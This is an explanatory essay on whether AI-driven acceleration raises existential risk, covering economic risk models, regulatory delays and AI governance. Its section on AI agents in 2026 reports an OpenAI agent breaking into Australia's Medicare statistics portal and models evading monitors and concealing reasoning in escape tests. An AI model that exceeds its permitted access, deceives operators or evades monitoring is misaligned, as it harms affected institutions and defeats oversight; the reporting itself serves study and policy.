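Even an accurate figure for productivity gains would leave their effect on the pace of progress uncertain. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold gain and estimated that doubling the overall pace would require one about ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making people five times faster would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have brought the pace close to double.

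### The measurements that would settle it

The companies hold much of the missing data. To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and how fast software efficiency has grown since 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also proposes tracking how researchers spend their time. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds of improvement are getting shorter.

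Experiments could answer questions that past data cannot. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how large a workforce is useful. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises.

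The most direct test of the chip bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff would barely help without more chips, a vast workforce of AI researchers would probably spend much of its time waiting for experiments.

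## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

If AI makes technology advance much faster, the total risk could rise or fall, because people would get through a dangerous period sooner but have less time to prepare for each new invention. Economists have built several models of this trade-off, and the results depend heavily on how people would use the extra time from slower progress.

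### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk, which he called "step risk". State risk accumulates the longer people remain in a given condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so people have a reason to build a defence early. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new technology, which people face once, however long the move takes. Launching the first superintelligent AI might be an example.

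Faster progress lowers state risk if it brings forward something that ends the danger, such as a way to deflect asteroids. It may raise transition risk by leaving less time for testing, safety research and new rules. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors called for slowing the race to superintelligence for this reason. A delay "gives society more time to prepare", Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026). But if people would not use the time to prepare, a delay only postpones the risk.

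An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the world has to get through 50 dangerous inventions, and the last one ends the danger. The chance of survival is

(1 − state risk per year)^years × (1 − risk per invention)^50

| Path | Years | State risk per year | Risk per invention | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Fast, and haste does no harm | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% |
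| Fast, at the break-even point | 10 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 14% |
| Fast, and haste does a lot of harm | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 23% |

The fast path avoids 90 years of state risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly nine percentage points. That is about 0.18 points for each of the 50 inventions, so the fast path is safer only if haste raises the risk of each invention from 0.1% to less than about 0.28%.

A higher state risk favours speed. At 0.5% a year, the total risk is 42% on the slow path and 26% on the fast path, even with the most harmful haste. The example also depends on the last invention ending the danger. If it does not, the state risk continues for the other 90 years. At the original state risk, the fast path with the most harmful haste then has a total risk of 30% over the century, against 14% for the slow path.

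### Getting rich enough to be safe

The most developed argument that faster progress lowers total risk comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In its simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, and the world passes through the same levels in the same order at any speed. Cumulative risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. In this model, faster progress lowers cumulative risk by shortening the time at every level.

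In this model, faster progress makes survival more likely if the yearly risk falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, so speed cannot make it more likely. Stopping is the worst choice in the model, because even a constant yearly risk of 0.1% leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

This model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can trade consumption for safety:

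yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for disease monitoring. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the risk responds to technology and to consumption.

While people are poor, they spend nothing on safety, so the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

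The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or below, people consume too much and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard value in economics.

In their simulation, the risk starts at 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, which gives a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

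Under the simulation's settings, people also give up at least 70% of their possible consumption within a century of starting to pay for safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, partly because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the real effort is still far smaller than the simulation's.

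Their argument therefore offers little support to people who want both fast progress and light regulation. Growth makes the world safer in the model largely because it brings forward the day when regulation becomes severe. In earlier models of this kind, richer societies choose to put more weight on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that this is a reason to take seriously the claim that safety deserves more consideration than faster growth.

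### When speed makes survival less likely

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that their result can reverse if protection improves on a fixed schedule instead of speeding up with technology. This is the asymmetric acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse described. In their example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner have protection divide the yearly risk by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now, while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If faster progress pushes k above 1, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

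Bad policy can also reverse the result. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a country becomes. Companies can face similar pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is above a critical size, the firms keep racing towards human-level AI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

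A safety policy can also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people may never take the necessary measures if AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is raising the risk.

Transition risk further weakens the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly transition risk as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Each invention carries the same risk at any speed if ζ is 1, and more risk at higher speeds if ζ is above 1. In the fast path where speed adds the most danger, progress is ten times as fast and each invention is five times as dangerous, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.7.

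Without a safety policy, faster progress raises total transition risk whenever ζ is above 1. A good policy can raise that threshold if the same protection covers many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new viruses does, but not if every laboratory has to buy its own equipment.

When both kinds of risk matter, the safest speed may be in the middle. In the example with 50 inventions, if ζ is 1.7 at every speed, the safest path takes about 54 years and has a 12% risk, which is lower than the risk of either the 10-year or the 100-year path.

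A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this to mean that people can outrun risk. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, the safest rate can be finite, and growing faster than that adds danger.

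### How much risk growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring. This differs from asking which speed is safest, because someone might knowingly accept a more dangerous path to become richer or live longer.

In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". It is worth continuing as long as

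growth per year ÷ extinction risk per year > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10. The right side is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where economists value a year of life at about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

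How long that takes depends on γ. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side is only 5, so they should not start at all.

Jones's second model treats the danger as a one-time risk that everyone faces when AI is switched on. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

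| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does, because consumption can make people better off only up to a limit. Longer lives increase the acceptable risk much more. In the last column, AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a benefit that people can weigh directly against the risk of dying. Bostrom's argument about lives lost to delay relies on the same comparison.

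Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The 91% depends partly on the assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

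These limits also assume that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the limits. The limits would also be lower if people could get much of the growth without AI, as Houlden (2024) shows in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*.

### Inventing quickly and adopting slowly

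A society could also develop a technology quickly but adopt it slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a new technology that would raise productivity in many industries but might turn out harmful. People learn about the danger over time, and an industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it.

Waiting is valuable in such a model because time without a disaster is evidence of safety. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 26%, and after twenty years to about 11%. People who wait can avoid locking their industries into a technology they would later regret.

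The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. It also finds that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. This applies when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because faster improvement then increases the possible damage too.

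In the model, companies adopt new technology too quickly if they do not bear the full cost of the damage it causes. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but is usually not enough, because some industries pose more danger than others.

The case for slow adoption disappears if people can easily return to the old technology, since they can then try the new one and stop if it causes harm. The case is also weaker if the danger shows up only in use, because people then learn little by waiting. Slow adoption does not protect against a system that does harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

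### Speeding up only the protective technologies

All these models treat technology as advancing as a whole. Bostrom favours differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may work better than changing the speed of all research, and give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer.

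The order of inventions can matter more than the overall speed. In the example with 50 inventions, suppose protective technologies arrive early enough to cut the fast path's risk from 0.5% per invention to 0.2%. The total risk then falls from 23% to about 10%, below the slow path's 14%.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar approach in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He called it d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, and wanted people to build technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include air filtration, early detection of epidemics, more secure software and online tools that help people judge what is true. He also wanted these technologies to be decentralized, because he feared a central authority strong enough to control every danger would itself be dangerous.

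The main objection is that defensive and offensive uses are often hard to separate. A tool that finds weaknesses in software helps owners repair them and attackers exploit them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research. It then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race to build more powerful models.

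Even a purely defensive technology can help an attacker. A country with good missile defences might risk striking first because it could stop much of the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972, partly for this reason.

The objection is much weaker for some technologies than for others. Cleaner indoor air is hard to use in an attack, but almost any improvement in general-purpose AI can help both attackers and defenders. Differential development is therefore easier to apply to pandemics than to AI.

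It also doesn't fully avoid the choice between fast and slow progress, because defences may not be ready in time. In 2025 Buterin suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if people urgently needed more time.

### How much safety a year of delay buys

Delay lowers the total risk only if preparation reduces transition risk faster than state risk builds up. Suppose launching a technology today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, state risk is 0.1% a year, and safety work cuts the launch risk by 5% of its current level every year. The first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by 0.5 percentage points and adds only about 0.1 points of state risk. After a little more than 30 years, the launch risk is about 2%, and another year of work would lower it by only 0.1 points, which that year's state risk would cancel out. If safety work halved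 the launch risk every year, waiting would stop helping after about six years.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this reasoning to an AI company that has just automated programming. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". At full speed, the company takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan assumes that half of this risk comes from operating the current model (state risk) and half from building stronger ones (transition risk).

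A pause at the beginning adds little risk in this scenario, because the first model is not very dangerous and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A year's pause for safety research lowers the total risk from 75% to 40%. However, Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of risk limits would lower the danger to about 40%, so this result is not independent evidence that pausing works.

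Gan's more useful result is about a regulator that might promise to keep the risk below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and to delay progress by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario, the regulator can't keep both promises under any plan. In one plan, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then repeats the original development schedule with the larger stock of chips it has by then. This plan meets both limits if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario, and at 69% the risk of catastrophe is 8%. However, customers get no service for two and a half years under this plan.

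In Gan's model, an early pause is beneficial because safety knowledge accumulates while capabilities stay fixed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people pay for safety with wealth that only further progress can bring. Both models could be right, but for different dangers. A company can study how to control an AI model before building a stronger one, but a poor country may need to grow before it can afford good disease monitoring.

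The most important unknown is how much a year of preparation lowers transition risk. Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. Researchers could measure parts of it, for example by testing how much six months of safety work reduces a model's attempts to escape or deceive its operators. But the risk of catastrophe might not fall as much as the number of test failures, especially if models learn to recognize when they are being tested.

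Estimates of state risk are also uncertain. The 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use matches a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change. They also cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so almost all of the 0.1% would have to come from human activity. Historians can count nuclear close calls, but they cannot observe how many would have led to extinction.

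Researchers can more easily measure whether protection speeds up along with technology. They can track how quickly companies fix software after someone finds a weakness, how long it takes to manufacture vaccines, what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on safety, and how long governments take to make and enforce rules for a new technology.

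## Whether laws and institutions can keep pace

Governments have often taken decades to limit a dangerous technology after the first credible warning. In 2011 the American legal scholar Gary Marchant described a pacing problem, the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. He argued that legislators write laws for the technology they know, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have become slower.

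AI technology changed while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on an AI system's intended use. ChatGPT, which people use for many different purposes, came out in November 2022, and the negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

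Lawmakers need to know what to restrict, so faster lawmaking alone would not be enough. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, so he advised choosing technologies that people could alter or abandon cheaply if things went wrong.

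Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, show how a technology's harms can be unknown when it is new. Chemists developed them around 1930, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty that later restricted them, notes that for decades nobody suspected they were harmful. A regulator in 1935 would therefore have had no reason to ask about their effect on the ozone layer.

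### Four slow responses

In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on particular hazards dated the first warnings and traced how people responded. The table gives the same information for three hazards the agency has studied and for nuclear weapons.

| Technology | First credible warning | First lasting limit | Delay | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
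| Leaded petrol | 1922, United States | 1972, Germany | 50 years | American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year by 1973 |
| Asbestos | 1898, Britain | 1931, Britain | 33 years | Two-thirds of long-serving workers in a 1930 study had asbestosis, a lung disease |
| CFCs | 1974, United States | 1978, United States | 4 years | Gases that damage the ozone layer for decades after their release |
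| Nuclear weapons | 1944, United States | 1963, international treaty | 19 years | Two destroyed cities, more than 400 atmospheric tests and over 30,000 warheads |

In the table, the nuclear warning is a memorandum in which the physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of a coming arms race, and the nuclear limit is the treaty that banned all but underground tests. The table leaves out very narrow or short-lived rules, such as New York State's ban on leaded petrol in the 1920s and the 1959 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

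The dangers of leaded petrol were foreseeable. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". A committee then studied 252 workers for seven months, found no good grounds for a ban and urged the government to pay for longer research. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the government never paid for it, and that the industry funded all the studies for the next 40 years.

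By then leaded fuel had become hard to replace. Engineers in the 1920s knew that alcohol also stopped engines from knocking, but the industry had largely forgotten this by the 1960s. American regulators ordered a phased reduction in lead in December 1973 to protect health. General Motors had already said that lead would have to be removed because it ruined the catalytic converters the company was about to install. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995. The share of young American children with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 4% in the early 1990s.

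Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which helped to hide the danger. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. But factories were gradually becoming less dusty, so their owners could always blame deaths on past conditions and claim that present conditions were safe, and nobody could prove them wrong for another generation.

Britain's 1931 asbestos rules did little to help. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* counts only two prosecutions by 1968, and Britain did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1999. The paper puts the likely toll in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the following decades. It also cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims.

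Neither leaded petrol nor asbestos was changing quickly, so the speed of the technology does not explain these delays. Officials did not follow up warnings, and companies with a great deal to lose controlled much of the evidence. Faster legislation would have made little difference without independent research.

The response to CFCs was much better. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most of their use in spray cans four years later. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. They acted before the science was complete and designed the treaty so that they could tighten it, which they did in 1990 by agreeing to phase out CFCs by 2000.

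Even so, the gases last so long that the damage continued. The European Commission (2016) notes that the Antarctic ozone hole of October 2006 was the largest on record at the time, 19 years after the treaty. A short delay can therefore do serious damage if nobody can undo the harm. If technology moved ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, a four-year delay would span forty years' worth of technical change.

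### Two quick responses

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The American government issued guidelines based on their work in June 1976, less than two years after the first appeal.

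It helped that only a few laboratories could do the work, that hardly anyone was selling products based on it, and that most American researchers depended on government funding. The government could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but this didn't work on private companies. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than the biologists had feared, and the government soon relaxed the rules. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause quickly, but not that a pause would last under strong commercial pressure or that this one prevented a disaster.

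The first Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months, compared with about four years for the previous record holder, the mumps vaccine of the 1960s. It was faster partly because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the technology behind the new vaccines. Governments also ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so manufacturers could start production during the trials. American regulators didn't need a new law, because in 2004 Congress had expanded their power to authorize medical products in an emergency.

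Regulatory successes get less attention than failures, so the famous failures are a biased sample. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) notes in its introduction that the agency's first volume covered only "a selection" of hazards. Most were cases in which serious harm had occurred. When a regulator prevents the harm, there is much less to study. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but relatively few in the United States. Kelsey could refuse because a 1938 law already required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

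The sample also leaves out most false alarms. In the early 1970s, for example, scientists feared that a fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy much of the ozone layer, but later research largely discounted this. In a chapter of the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed examples of needless regulation and judged only four to be genuine. Most of the rest were real risks, open questions or alarms that had led to no regulation. This is some evidence that regulators act too late more often than too early. But the count depends on which cases critics had complained about, and it doesn't compare the losses from acting too late with those from acting too early.

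### AI agents in 2026

OpenAI introduced a system in September 2026 for investigating and publishing cases in which its models act without permission or evade oversight. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the last four "critical", but it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

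One case led to a dispute with a government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament:

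| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs. It then took about four weeks to send a warning to an address for tip-offs from the public. The government took nine more days to pass the warning to the prime minister's office and the national AI safety institute, so most of the delay came before any official could have acted.

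The direct harm was small: the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. But according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing. The government ordered an inquiry into why its own security agencies had missed the breach and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. It hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

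Companies may find it harder to detect such behaviour in future. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that these models have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when a tester asks them to.

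A law that requires companies to report incidents does little good if the companies can't detect them. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did. Because the models were instructed to escape, the test doesn't show how often they would try it unprompted. The institute also found that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

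### What the current rules require

The newest American commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

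State and European laws impose legal duties.

| Law | Timetable | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large AI developers publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
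| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine companies in August 2026 | Developers document their models, and those with the most powerful models also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Suppliers of AI for purposes such as hiring or policing manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible |

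The pacing problem can persist after a law is passed. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, while the EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The largest AI company has revenue of about $65 billion a year, so California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue, and the EU's would be almost $2 billion.

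None of these laws would clearly have made OpenAI warn Australia sooner. California defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a breach of health statistics probably would not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had until about August 27 to tell California, because the 15-day deadline starts at discovery and nobody noticed the breach for weeks. The law would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

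Another gap is companies' internal use of AI, because many duties apply only when a company releases a model. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a public product. California requires large developers to summarize the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI. But Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules either cover AI-led research inside companies inadequately or do not specify what the companies should measure.

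### The case against early rules

Opponents of early regulation draw the opposite lesson from Collingridge. They argue that if nobody can foresee the harm, lawmakers will probably restrict the wrong thing, and the restriction may outlast the reason for it.

California's law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, a developer could match such a model three years later with about 4 × 10^24 calculations, far below the threshold. The law would still cover the largest new models, which might be the most dangerous, but would miss smaller ones with abilities that worry lawmakers today. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring regular reviews of the threshold.

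Rules can also protect dominant companies, because large firms can afford lawyers and auditors more easily. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found evidence of this after the EU's data-protection law took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They mostly kept the biggest suppliers, such as Google, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, although it persisted in advertising. California and New York try to avoid this problem by applying the main duties in their AI laws only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

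The most serious danger is that a rule might block something that protects people. In the United States, the emergency powers that later sped up Covid-19 vaccines first delayed testing. After the government declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, laboratories needed emergency authorization to use their own tests on patients. The government's test was faulty, and for most of February hardly anyone else could offer one. Regulators relaxed the requirement on February 29, but by then the virus was spreading undetected.

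This argument is strong against broad bans and slow approval processes but much weaker against reporting rules, which leave companies free to build protective tools. Early regulation is risky because regulators lack information, and reports provide some of it. Reporting still costs money and can expose trade secrets. Chan and colleagues warn about stronger powers, because a badly designed mechanism for slowing research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

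### Preparing before an emergency

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. This partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers can create a power while there is still time to debate it but leave it unused until the danger is clearer, as Congress did with emergency authorization for medical products.

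Governments first need information. They could require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their software is improving and how they supervise the AI systems they use internally. They could also require independent testing before a company uses a new model internally, or place inspectors inside the company, as the American nuclear regulator already does at power plants.

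Governments could hold more forceful measures in reserve. They could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards, limit how much a company's AI may improve within a given period, or agree procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research. Because rival countries would fear falling behind, Chan and colleagues want research now on how to verify an international agreement to slow down. They also propose war games, the sharing of incident reports between countries, and help for officials to use AI safely so that governments can respond faster.

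Deciding when to use the powers is the difficult part. Chan and colleagues leave the thresholds open, and companies hold most of the evidence. A government may stop useful research over a false alarm if it sets the trigger too low, but if the trigger is too high, the explosion may be well under way before anyone acts. A fixed trigger also gives companies a reason to keep their reported figures just below it, so inspectors would need access to the underlying data.

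Governments can fix some of the delays without waiting for agreement on these questions. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unnoticed for about a day and a half. A direct line between AI companies and national security agencies, staffed around the clock, would not require a new law.

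## Whether optimistic forecasts give danger too little weight

The complaint that optimists underrate danger can mean three things. An optimist may give danger too little attention. An optimist may discuss it at length but put its probability too low. Or an optimist may reason unevenly, extrapolating technical capability with confidence while assuming on much weaker grounds that defences and institutions will keep up.

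Readers can see how much attention a book gives to danger, but a low estimate of the danger's probability is much harder to prove wrong. They can detect uneven reasoning only by comparing the support for the predicted benefits with the support for the predicted dangers. Kurzweil is the best test case because he has published detailed forecasts of both over more than two decades.

### Attention: what Kurzweil left out

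In an October 2005 review, Bill Hibbard called Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* a good book, but found it "puzzling" that the section on dangers (pages 397 to 400) covered genetic engineering and nanobots and left out AI. Kurzweil discussed AI briefly twenty pages later. He wrote that people will carry it in their bodies and brains, so it "will reflect our values because it will be us".

Hibbard responded to Kurzweil by asking, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to get the technology first and to decide whether anyone else could have it. Without regulation, he thought, AI would extend existing military and economic competition until the gap in intelligence between some people and others was wider than the gap between people and their pets today. He added that Kurzweil's argument would also rule out controls on nuclear weapons, since those too are built by "us".

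This is a good objection, because Kurzweil's sentence deals at most with machines that turn against their owners. Hibbard was also worried about machines that obey their owners perfectly, which a small group could use against everyone else.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil spends some 20 pages on perils, including AI with the wrong values, viruses that terrorists design with AI, and nanobots that devastate the planet by accident, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). The reviewer complains that he treats these as unlikely. It was therefore fair to say in 2005 that Kurzweil paid too little attention to the dangers of AI, but that criticism is weak now. It was never fair about engineered viruses, since he had asked Congress to fund defences against them. The criticism fits Andreessen much better, because he dismisses existential risk as a slogan in his manifesto.

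### Probability: what the surveys can show

The historian Michael Bess thinks Kurzweil's view of history makes disaster seem less likely than it is. Bess writes in *Appendix L* that Kurzweil sees the cosmos as developing towards a goal, much as an acorn grows into an oak. He finds this vision "missing a sense of the tragic". He argues that after Auschwitz and Hiroshima people know how destructive they can be, and that Kennedy and Khrushchev came very close to nuclear war in October 1962. He concludes that humanity probably has no fixed destiny.

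Kurzweil draws hope from the same history, but we can't infer a probability from either the close call or the escape. Bess offers a plausible reason why Kurzweil might underestimate the risk, but he hasn't shown that Kurzweil does. This is hard to judge because Kurzweil says human survival is in question without giving a figure.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The survey asked about policy, and this result does not show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone might want to slow down even if they put the risk at 1%.

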